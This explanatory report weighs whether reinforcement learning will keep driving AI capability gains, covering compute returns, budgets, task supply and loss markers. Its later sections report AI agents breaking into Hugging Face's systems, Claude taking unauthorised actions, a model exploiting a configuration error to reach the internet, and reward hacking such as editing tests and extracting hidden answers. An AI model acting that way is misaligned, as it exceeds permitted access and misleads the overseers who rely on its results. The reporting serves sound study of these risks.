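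Ord also thinks RL mainly lets a model make good use of a longer chain of thought. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was not a reasoning model, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic probably built from it. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 did only somewhat better. Most of its advantage appeared when it used about 30 times as many. The developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every use. On this view RL can still make a model more dangerous, but mainly when used by people who can afford long runs.

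### From an exam score to a GPT generation

Ord wanted to know how much RL would match one of the famous steps in OpenAI's series of models. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. He cites two estimates, one of them from programs that play board games, that it takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute to match 100 times more training. RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as test-time compute, so three steps become six:

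$$10^2 \text{ (pretraining)} \approx 10^3 \text{ (test time)} \approx 10^6 \text{ (RL)}.$$

A gain the size of one GPT generation would therefore take about a million times more RL compute. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculates that to use a million times more compute, xAI would have to replace each of those GPUs with five data centres as large as xAI's existing one, then run them on five years of the world's electricity production.

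The million-fold figure comes from multiplying exponents, so it is much less certain than the slopes. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, instead of twice as many, the requirement would fall from a million-fold to about 32,000-fold. The board-game estimate also may not apply to language models.

A GPT generation is also a very large unit of progress, and a model can cross a danger threshold with a much smaller gain. o3 outscored the expert virologists after probably a single tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord himself allowed that scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times could bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability" beyond GPT-5. His argument is much stronger against a long series of such jumps than against the next one.

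### How much a model can learn from one rollout

Ord had already proposed a reason for RL's inefficiency in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The reason concerns how much information training gives the model, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

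In pretraining, every token of text tells the model something. A choice among some 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain once the model has become good at predicting text. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to write a complete rollout before it gets any information at all. If a share $p$ of its rollouts pass, each result carries on average at most

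$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum, at a 50% pass rate, is 1 bit. At 25% it is 0.81 bits, and at 1% only about 0.08, because a failure that was almost certain to happen reveals very little.

In the earlier calendar task, 4 of 16 rollouts passed. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the model generates 160,000 tokens to get 16 results that together carry at most 13 bits. The same number of tokens in pretraining, at 3 bits each, would provide 480,000 bits, about 37,000 times as many. A rollout of 10,000 tokens is realistic for mathematics, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and a later version used about 23,000.

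Agentic tasks widen the gap. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens, including the text it read, on each long software task in its tests. Ord guesses that about 1 million of those tokens were output. Training on such tasks with a pass-or-fail reward would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens written.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not learn everything that pretraining offers, and much of it is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. By contrast, whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful to know. Developers can also award partial credit, which may provide more than one bit per rollout, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way.

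Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits how broadly RL teaches more than how deeply. DeepMind's game-playing programs became far better than people at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. If Ord is right, RL should produce fewer surprises of that kind. A jump in hacking would be likely when developers train on hacking or something close to it, and a jump in biology would need separate training in biology.

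### Whether scarce information explains the slope

The information argument has a gap, because a constant disadvantage can't make a slope shallower. Suppose that RL gets $k$ times less out of each unit of compute than pretraining does. In the formula for a straight line on a logarithmic chart, $C$ becomes $C/k$:

$$a + b\log_{10}(C/k) = (a - b\log_{10}k) + b\log_{10}C.$$

A constant disadvantage, even a factor of 10,000, would move RL's whole line down but leave $b$, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, the same. The disadvantage can explain a shallower slope only if it grows as training goes on.

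Longer rollouts would reduce the accuracy gained from additional RL compute. As DeepSeek trained its R1 models with RL, the average rollout grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If rollout length is proportional to the number of steps $t$ so far, total compute grows as $t^2$, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length.

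Ord estimates that RL needs six tenfold increases in compute where pretraining needs two, a ratio of three. Growing rollouts halve the slope, which explains a ratio of two. Repeated practice on the same problems might explain some of the rest, since a model learns less that is useful on other tasks with each new pass.

Developers can address both causes by adding new problems and by limiting the length of rollouts, which Khatri and colleagues did, although difficult tasks may need long ones. If this lowered the ratio from three to two, a GPT-sized gain would take 10,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more. That would still be expensive, but the poor slope would be partly a result of how developers trained the early reasoning models, and OpenAI's charts couldn't show how much of it is permanent.

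### How quickly the cheap increases run out

Epoch AI's argument depends on the size of a developer's computing budget, which RL has to share with pretraining, rather than on the slope. In May 2025 Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP as a rough guide to the scale of RL at the time, and put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap of about 170-fold. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in seven to eleven months, or slightly longer if total training compute also grew. Epoch AI therefore thought that RL compute would probably catch up by 2026, and that its growth would then slow to fourfold a year.

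A simple example shows why the change is abrupt. Fix pretraining at 1 unit of compute and put all growth into RL.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Time needed at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times | 19 months |

Raising RL compute from 0.1 to 1 times pretraining compute less than doubles total training compute, so a developer could do it quickly by moving processors from other work. Raising it from 1 to 10 times multiplies the total by 5.5, which requires new data centres. If the developer also wants to increase pretraining, RL compute will grow even more slowly than the table suggests.

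Ord used the same arithmetic. He estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while the total cost of training had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would have to come almost entirely from larger budgets. At fourfold growth a year, it would take

$$\frac{\log_{10} 1{,}000{,}000}{\log_{10} 4} \approx 10 \text{ years}.$$

On Ord's exchange rate, a full GPT-sized gain would take ten years if developers quadrupled their compute every year. That estimate is probably optimistic, because developers would have to sustain that growth for a decade. But a tenfold increase in compute would take only about 20 months at the same pace.

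### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Epoch AI accepted part of Ord's case in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agreed that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, using more tokens often seems more efficient than doing more RL, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs productive. But it considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because Ord had estimated his slopes from a few data points and outsiders don't know the training details that often change such trends.

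Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI's early RL methods may have been inefficient, since the company had little reason to improve them when RL was a tiny part of the training bill. Epoch AI thinks that algorithms, tasks and environments have probably improved considerably since o3. It cites an experiment in which a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each rollout with the others in its group. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that the slope can change but not what OpenAI's slope is.

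How much this matters depends on the kind of improvement, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, better algorithms double the effectiveness of RL compute every year, so effective RL compute grows eightfold a year instead of fourfold. In the second, a better method doubles, once, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. RL then needs the same number of tenfold increases as test-time compute for a given gain, and the increase in RL compute needed for a GPT-sized gain falls from a millionfold to 1,000-fold.

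| Increase in RL compute needed | Years at fourfold growth | Years at eightfold effective growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times (Ord's estimate) | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times (slope doubled) | 5.0 | 3.3 |

These illustrations are not forecasts, but they show that the debate should focus on the slope, since doubling it saves more time than doubling efficiency every year. A change in slope well within the range of that small experiment would halve the wait.

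Epoch AI also questions whether test-time compute can always replace RL. Earlier models could not do some tasks, including many in METR's suite, however long they worked, and these tasks became possible only after more RL. Ord's exchange rate does not apply to such tasks, because no number of extra tokens would have produced the same result. AISI's hardest practice network, which GPT-6 Astra solved and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, may be such a task, although Astra's success could be due to a better base model rather than more RL.

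Ord's worry about the cost of long chains of thought also looks less lasting because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

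Some of the fall in cost may be an artefact, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to act as capable agents. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest network at about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's median cost. High prices may delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but on this evidence they offer poor long-term protection.

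Epoch AI's reply weakens the case for very poor returns much more than the case for limited room for growth. Better algorithms can get more from each unit of compute, but even with them, a developer can no longer increase RL compute tenfold by moving a small part of its budget.

### RL's share of training compute

That period should have ended by 2026, according to Epoch AI's forecast. xAI seems to have reached that point early. Its chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 presented RL compute as about equal to pretraining compute, a month after SemiAnalysis had described spending on RL as generally small. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached equality but were probably close.

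Evidence from 2026 also suggests that RL's share of training compute has risen, though much of it is indirect. In January SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that RL and other later training alone had produced 18 months of gains. If so, RL's share must have risen, since the amount of pretraining behind each model stayed the same. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute for RL than for pretraining its base. Digital Applied, which sells AI services, also claims that the leading laboratories now use more compute for RL than for pretraining, but a specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

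RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that processors run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, where they spend much of the time generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a GPU-hour of RL performs half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining. A company that divided its GPU-hours equally between the two would therefore devote a third of its FLOP to RL, half as much as to pretraining.

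The forecast of convergence therefore fits xAI and Cursor, and it is plausible but unconfirmed for the three developers that matter most here. It would be wrong about them if they had decided to keep RL compute well below pretraining compute, and some theoretical work suggests they might have good reason to.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to small models and uses it to calculate the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share rises with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, and pretraining gets the rest. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its model RL's best share rises and then falls as the total budget grows.

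The two results disagree about what happens with larger budgets, and the first covers budgets of at most 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the largest runs in 2025. A company might also give RL more than the calculated share to teach skills that ordinary text can't, such as operating a particular kind of software. But if either result holds at scale, an efficient developer would stop shifting its budget towards RL well before RL took most of it. RL would then have less room to grow within an existing budget than Epoch AI supposed.

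The models of 2026 don't give a clean test of whether progress slows after convergence, because pretraining changed too. Ord wrote in 2025 that the scaling of pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, broadly support him up to GPT-5.2, whose base model scored little better than GPT-4's. They then show a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Ord is concerned that OpenAI's method of measurement may have produced the shape of the graph. If the improvement is real, his broader forecast that compute would become a weaker source of progress looks too pessimistic. His estimate of the returns from RL could still be correct, since better base models may have made up for poor returns.

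### Runs that developers chose to pause

In 2026 developers also held back RL for reasons unrelated to returns or budgets. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until 28 August, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs after that.

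Anthropic did something similar after its own agents took unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause on 1 September. By then Anthropic had resumed most of its RL, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

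OpenAI paused RL on its most advanced models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause at about 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident itself to 2 September. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had barred internet access during the training of these models.

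OpenAI's two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, were short relative to the growth in RL compute. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 10% in 25 days. Monitoring may have a larger effect than the pauses over time. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which includes generating rollouts. If monitoring raised the total compute needed for RL by a fifth, it would cancel about seven weeks of growth.

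Both figures are far short of the 20 months that a tenfold increase would take. Anthropic's selective pause could still affect hazardous skills more than its length suggests. If Anthropic held back the environments that teach a model to attack computer systems, that ability would improve more slowly even while total RL compute kept growing.

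## The case that the supply of checkable tasks sets the limit

A developer with unlimited compute would still need tasks to train on. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but SemiAnalysis pointed out in January 2026 that no comparable stock of RL tasks exists, and that people have to build most of them from scratch. Some researchers expect RL to slow down for this reason, even if its returns are good and budgets keep growing.

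A task is usable only if a program or another model can score the attempts, because a training run produces far more of them than people could grade. The task's difficulty also has to suit the model being trained.

### Pass rates of 0%, 50% and 100%

In the calendar example, the model learned nothing from a group of 16 attempts if all of them passed or all of them failed. When a task's pass rate is 0% or 100%, the developer therefore pays for attempts that don't change the model.

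If 8 of the 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5 and each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5, so the total upward push is 8 × 0.5 = 4. With $k$ passes the push is $k(1 - k/16)$, which falls to 0.94 when only one attempt passes. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the push is largest when exactly half the attempts pass.

Tasks close to either extreme often produce a useless group by chance. For a task with pass rate $p$ and a group of $n$ attempts, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, give the probability that all the attempts end the same way as

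$$(1-p)^n + p^n.$$

A developer can instead keep sampling until it has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

attempts. The cost rises steeply towards both ends.

| Pass rate | Chance that 16 attempts teach nothing | Average attempts needed for one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |
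| 1% | 85% | 100 |
| 10% | 19% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 99% | 85% | 100 |
| 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build RL environments. Several wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance that every attempt fails and the model learns nothing is 72% with 16 attempts and 8% with 128. More compute can therefore make some hard tasks usable, but it doesn't help with tasks that the model never passes.

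### How training uses up a set of tasks

As a model improves, it starts to solve some of its training tasks on every attempt. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports this in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. The share of problems the model always solved kept rising, so it learned from fewer problems in each batch. The researchers began replacing those problems, and the ones it always failed, with others from the set. AIME accuracy rose from 42% to 50%, but this filtering can only find useful problems that are already in the set.

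Other problems are too hard from the start. After ordinary training on the difficult problems used in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model could solve only about 35% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Giving the model the opening of a correct solution and letting it finish made many of the rest learnable, but this method requires someone to have a correct solution already.

As a model improves, it can also solve new tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a mixture of tasks that the model at first solves 0%, 5% or 30% of the time. After some training, it begins to solve the tasks it had always failed. The developer might drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. By the formula above, such a task still gives 84% of the maximum push, so dropping it makes sense mainly if the developer has better tasks to replace it.

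Jerry Wu, who runs the environment company Halluminate, thinks environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, Inc. Russia reports. At that rate, complexity would grow six- to tenfold in 20 months, which is how long compute takes to grow tenfold if it quadruples every year. Wu sells environments, so he has an interest in saying that old ones become outdated. But ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* also finds that environments lose value as models improve, which encourages vendors to sell each one to as many customers as possible while it is still useful.

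### Skills that need hundreds of experts

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that tasks are also narrow. RL can only reinforce a solution that the model has some chance of producing, so developers first pay experts to demonstrate the skill. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. He cites job listings as evidence, including one for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

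In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who compares current AI with expert systems, an older kind of AI for which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Developers now collect worked examples instead, but Millidge thinks they still depend on specialists for each new ability. Patel also recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, few of which justify their own training programme.

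This is a good argument that whole jobs won't be automated quickly, but a weaker one against jumps in a particular ability. A developer that wants a model to be better at finding software flaws can concentrate its spending on that skill and ignore most office work.

### Why a checkable task may still be hard to practise

Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast adds a second requirement, which he calls grindability. A task is grindable if a thousand copies of a model can attempt it in parallel, each from the same starting point, in a simulator that developers can reset. Software repair is grindable because each copy of the model can have its own copy of the code.

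Patel uses this to explain why models have been slower to learn to operate websites and desktop software than to write code. A developer can easily check whether a model has bought the right item, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain note that Amazon already blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. Patel acknowledges other causes, such as the shortage of good visual material in pretraining and the amount of a model's working memory that video takes up, but his essay doesn't separate their effects.

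Developers can build copies of popular websites, but the work is slow. For other skills, they can't build a copy at all. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech made the difference. A handful of real elections wouldn't be enough, because models learn so little from each attempt. However, developers can copy a practice network for hacking as easily as a code repository, so the difficulty of making copies limits hacking much less than politics or business.

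### What environments cost

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000. Very complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like the messaging service Slack at around $300,000. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks. Buyers who want an environment to themselves pay four to five times as much.

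Compute can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts at a task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480.$$

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task would then be a false economy if the cheaper version taught the model less. The calculation comes from employees of Mechanize, which sells RL tasks. It uses a forecast of attempt length and a retail price for tokens, which is presumably higher than a developer's own cost. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which they considered typical in August 2025, the total falls to $480.

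The largest developers can afford many tasks at these prices. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year (cited in Barber and Denain). If all of it went on tasks at the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion, so even a billion-dollar task budget is small by comparison.

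The supply has grown in response. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse for later models. The Information reported that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (relayed by 茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026). In November the company raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

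These figures don't measure the market for RL environments, because Mercor also sells other kinds of data and assessment. The same problem affects the estimate that Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that there is no separate figure for RL environments.

Barber and Denain's interviewees were more worried about quality than money. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher wondered how to stop contractors from having a chatbot write the tasks. Even with more money, it takes time to find people who can supervise this work, so the supply of good tasks may grow more slowly than spending on them.

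### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited tests instead of fixing the code, also wastes training tasks. A model asked to fix a program might find a human's fix in a later version of the project and copy it. The tests pass, but the model hasn't practiced finding faults. The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality in an environment.

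Training can spread cheating quickly. Suppose that 1 of 16 attempts at a hard task succeeds honestly, 5 succeed by cheating and 10 fail. The average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, so each successful attempt, honest or not, has an advantage of +0.625. Because there are five times as many cheating successes, training pushes the model towards cheating five times as strongly as towards the honest method. If the model eventually cheats on every attempt, its pass rate is 100% and it learns nothing more from the task. Hard tasks are particularly vulnerable because honest successes are rare, and these are the tasks a developer most needs as its models improve.

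Reward hacking therefore leaves a developer with fewer usable tasks than it bought. Someone has to find and close each loophole or discard the task. One founder said that finding and closing loopholes takes "many many iterations". Barber and Denain report that models' behavior had improved over the previous year, but cheating remained a leading concern.

Cheating can badly distort a measurement, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, shows (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, meaning the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests. METR calculated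 the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

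Developers who track an RL run by its score face a similar problem. Counting every suspicious attempt as a failure doesn't solve it, because they may then underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly.

### Tasks written by models

The best-supported reply to the shortage is that models can write the tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an AI agent that created 1,827 environments, including their tools and tasks. Another agent built working copies of software projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the model could practise on problems people had reported and fixed there. According to SemiAnalysis, that training included 24,667 coding tasks.

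Building tasks from real repairs means discarding most of the candidates. SemiAnalysis describes a public project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, under 5% of the total. Developers can get more by having a model insert faults into working code. A program runs the tests and keeps the task if at least one now fails. The original code is a known solution, and breaking a program is usually easier than repairing it, so a model can produce tasks that it can't yet solve reliably. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that such a process yielded about 800,000 checkable software tasks in at least nine programming languages, though not all of them necessarily went into RL.

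Models can also build the simulated workplaces that Patel considered laborious to make. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments for activities such as shopping and travel, each with a database that lets a program check what the agent changed. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes coding agents that copied applications, usually needing three to five rounds of revision before the copy matched recordings of people using the original closely enough. *MintAct* (2026) generates entire phone and desktop systems, and people check the basic version.

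The savings could be very large. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average cost of about $4 per environment generated by the AutoEnv system, compared with $20,000 for a website copy from a vendor. The two products probably differ greatly in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many hastily generated website copies were too buggy to be useful. *Fara-1.5* also found that variety mattered more than volume, so 800,000 similar repairs may be much less useful than 800,000 varied ones.

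Generated tasks can also become harder as the model improves. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes RLVE, a set of 400 environments that raise the difficulty automatically once the model gets more than 90% right. The RLVE paper also reported a scaling law, a regular relationship between the number of environments and performance.

Large, widely used models have been trained partly on coding tasks written by models, so this reply works at scale for coding. The evidence is thinner for office software, where most published projects are smaller. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) adds that these methods work only in domains that somebody can specify in code. They therefore don't help with Patel's examples of elections and court cases.

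### Grading work that has no single right answer

A second reply is that many tasks without a fixed answer can still be graded. An expert writes a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain, and another model uses it to award marks. For a business plan, the list might include costs that add up and the names of the main competitors.

Large developers already train this way. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI combined rubric-graded tasks with checkable ones when it trained Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Alibaba used RL in more than 20 domains for its Qwen-3 models and used other models to grade the work where no reference answer existed. *QUEST* (2026) generated both its research tasks and their rubrics automatically. Its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, outperformed other recent open-weight agents overall, whose parameters anyone can download,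 and nearly matched closed ones. However, *QUEST* combined RL with two other kinds of training, so the result doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

Rubrics have therefore been used at scale, but how much they improve models at that scale is unknown. They still require experts, since SemiAnalysis found that people wrote most of them. A model can also learn to get high scores from its judge without doing good work. Patel and AJ cite GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering partly because OpenAI had trained it on users' preferences. Better models should be harder to fool when they act as judges, so this method may improve as models do.

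### Self-play and real work

In self-play, a program practises against copies of itself. In Go, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so each side wins about half the time, which is the most informative pass rate. A language model could similarly set tasks for another copy of itself and make them harder as that copy improved. *Qwen-AgentWorld* mentions several research projects in which the agent and its environment develop together, but no large developer appears to have shown that this works at scale for language models. A model that invents its own tasks may invent impossible ones or grade them wrongly, problems that Go avoids because its rules guarantee a fair contest and a clear winner.

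Real work is a more established source of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek turns coding sessions by its employees and outside partners into RL environments. The company keeps the most complex sessions and those in which the model did badly, so the tasks match the model's current weaknesses. It also builds environments from failures that employees report. According to SemiAnalysis, user data allows the programming-tool companies Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory.

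Patel wants models to learn from all the work they do after release. He estimates that a laboratory uses 30% to 50% of its compute to serve users, and that this contributes almost nothing to improving the model. DeepSeek's method captures only part of this experience, because it works by turning a session into a task that the model can attempt repeatedly and a program can check. That conversion is fairly easy for code. Nobody has shown at scale that a model can learn directly from a single negotiation or a year spent running a business.

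## The case that pretraining, not reinforcement learning, produces the new capabilities

Returns, budgets and task supply would all matter less if RL mainly draws out abilities that a model already has. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 that new abilities arise as pretraining loss falls, and that RL and other later methods then elicit them. If he is right, the loss of base models is a better guide to the next dangerous ability than the amount of RL that follows.

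Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Both men published loss figures that AI companies normally keep secret, and these figures are the best public evidence on the question.

### Pachocki's markers

Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it compactly because it only has to record its prediction errors. In his simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a compressor on a huge and varied body of data, and then applies prompting, fine-tuning or RL to bring out particular abilities. Pretraining has already created those abilities, without anyone choosing them in advance.

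OpenAI tracks this progress with log-perplexity, which it measures on a fixed set of code held out from its own codebase. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ before seeing it, the log-perplexity over $n$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i.$$

The model then gives the correct next token a typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) of $e^{-L}$, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in the field.

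| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities of an unknown kind |

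These small steps compound over a long text. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 100-token passage $e^{15}$, or about 3 million, times more probable. That may help explain why slight improvements matter for long programs or proofs, though it doesn't explain why a particular skill appears at a particular loss.

Pachocki's best example of elicitation is GPT-4. He writes that it could already make good use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to train for that ability and so build its reasoning models. His most striking example is from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

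The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 could soon be tested. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the rate of decline since early 2026 at 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI's internal models would enter the range in early 2027. But Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear there, and he admits that nobody could have predicted which would appear at the earlier markers. People can use such a forecast to prepare for a surprise, but not to learn whether it will come in hacking or in biology.

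The markers also show only a correlation between lower loss and new abilities. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but points out that everything about these models keeps improving, so a lower loss will accompany almost any new ability. The upgrade to 0.76 may also have included more RL.

OpenAI's danger ratings fit his view in cybersecurity but not in biology. Its cyber ratings rose from High for GPT-5.3-Codex to Critical for GPT-6 Astra in the same months that loss fell quickly. In biology, o3's virology result and the first High rating both came in 2025, when loss was still nearly flat apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5.

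### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. His figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and IT之家, another Chinese technology outlet, reports nearly all of them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
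| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

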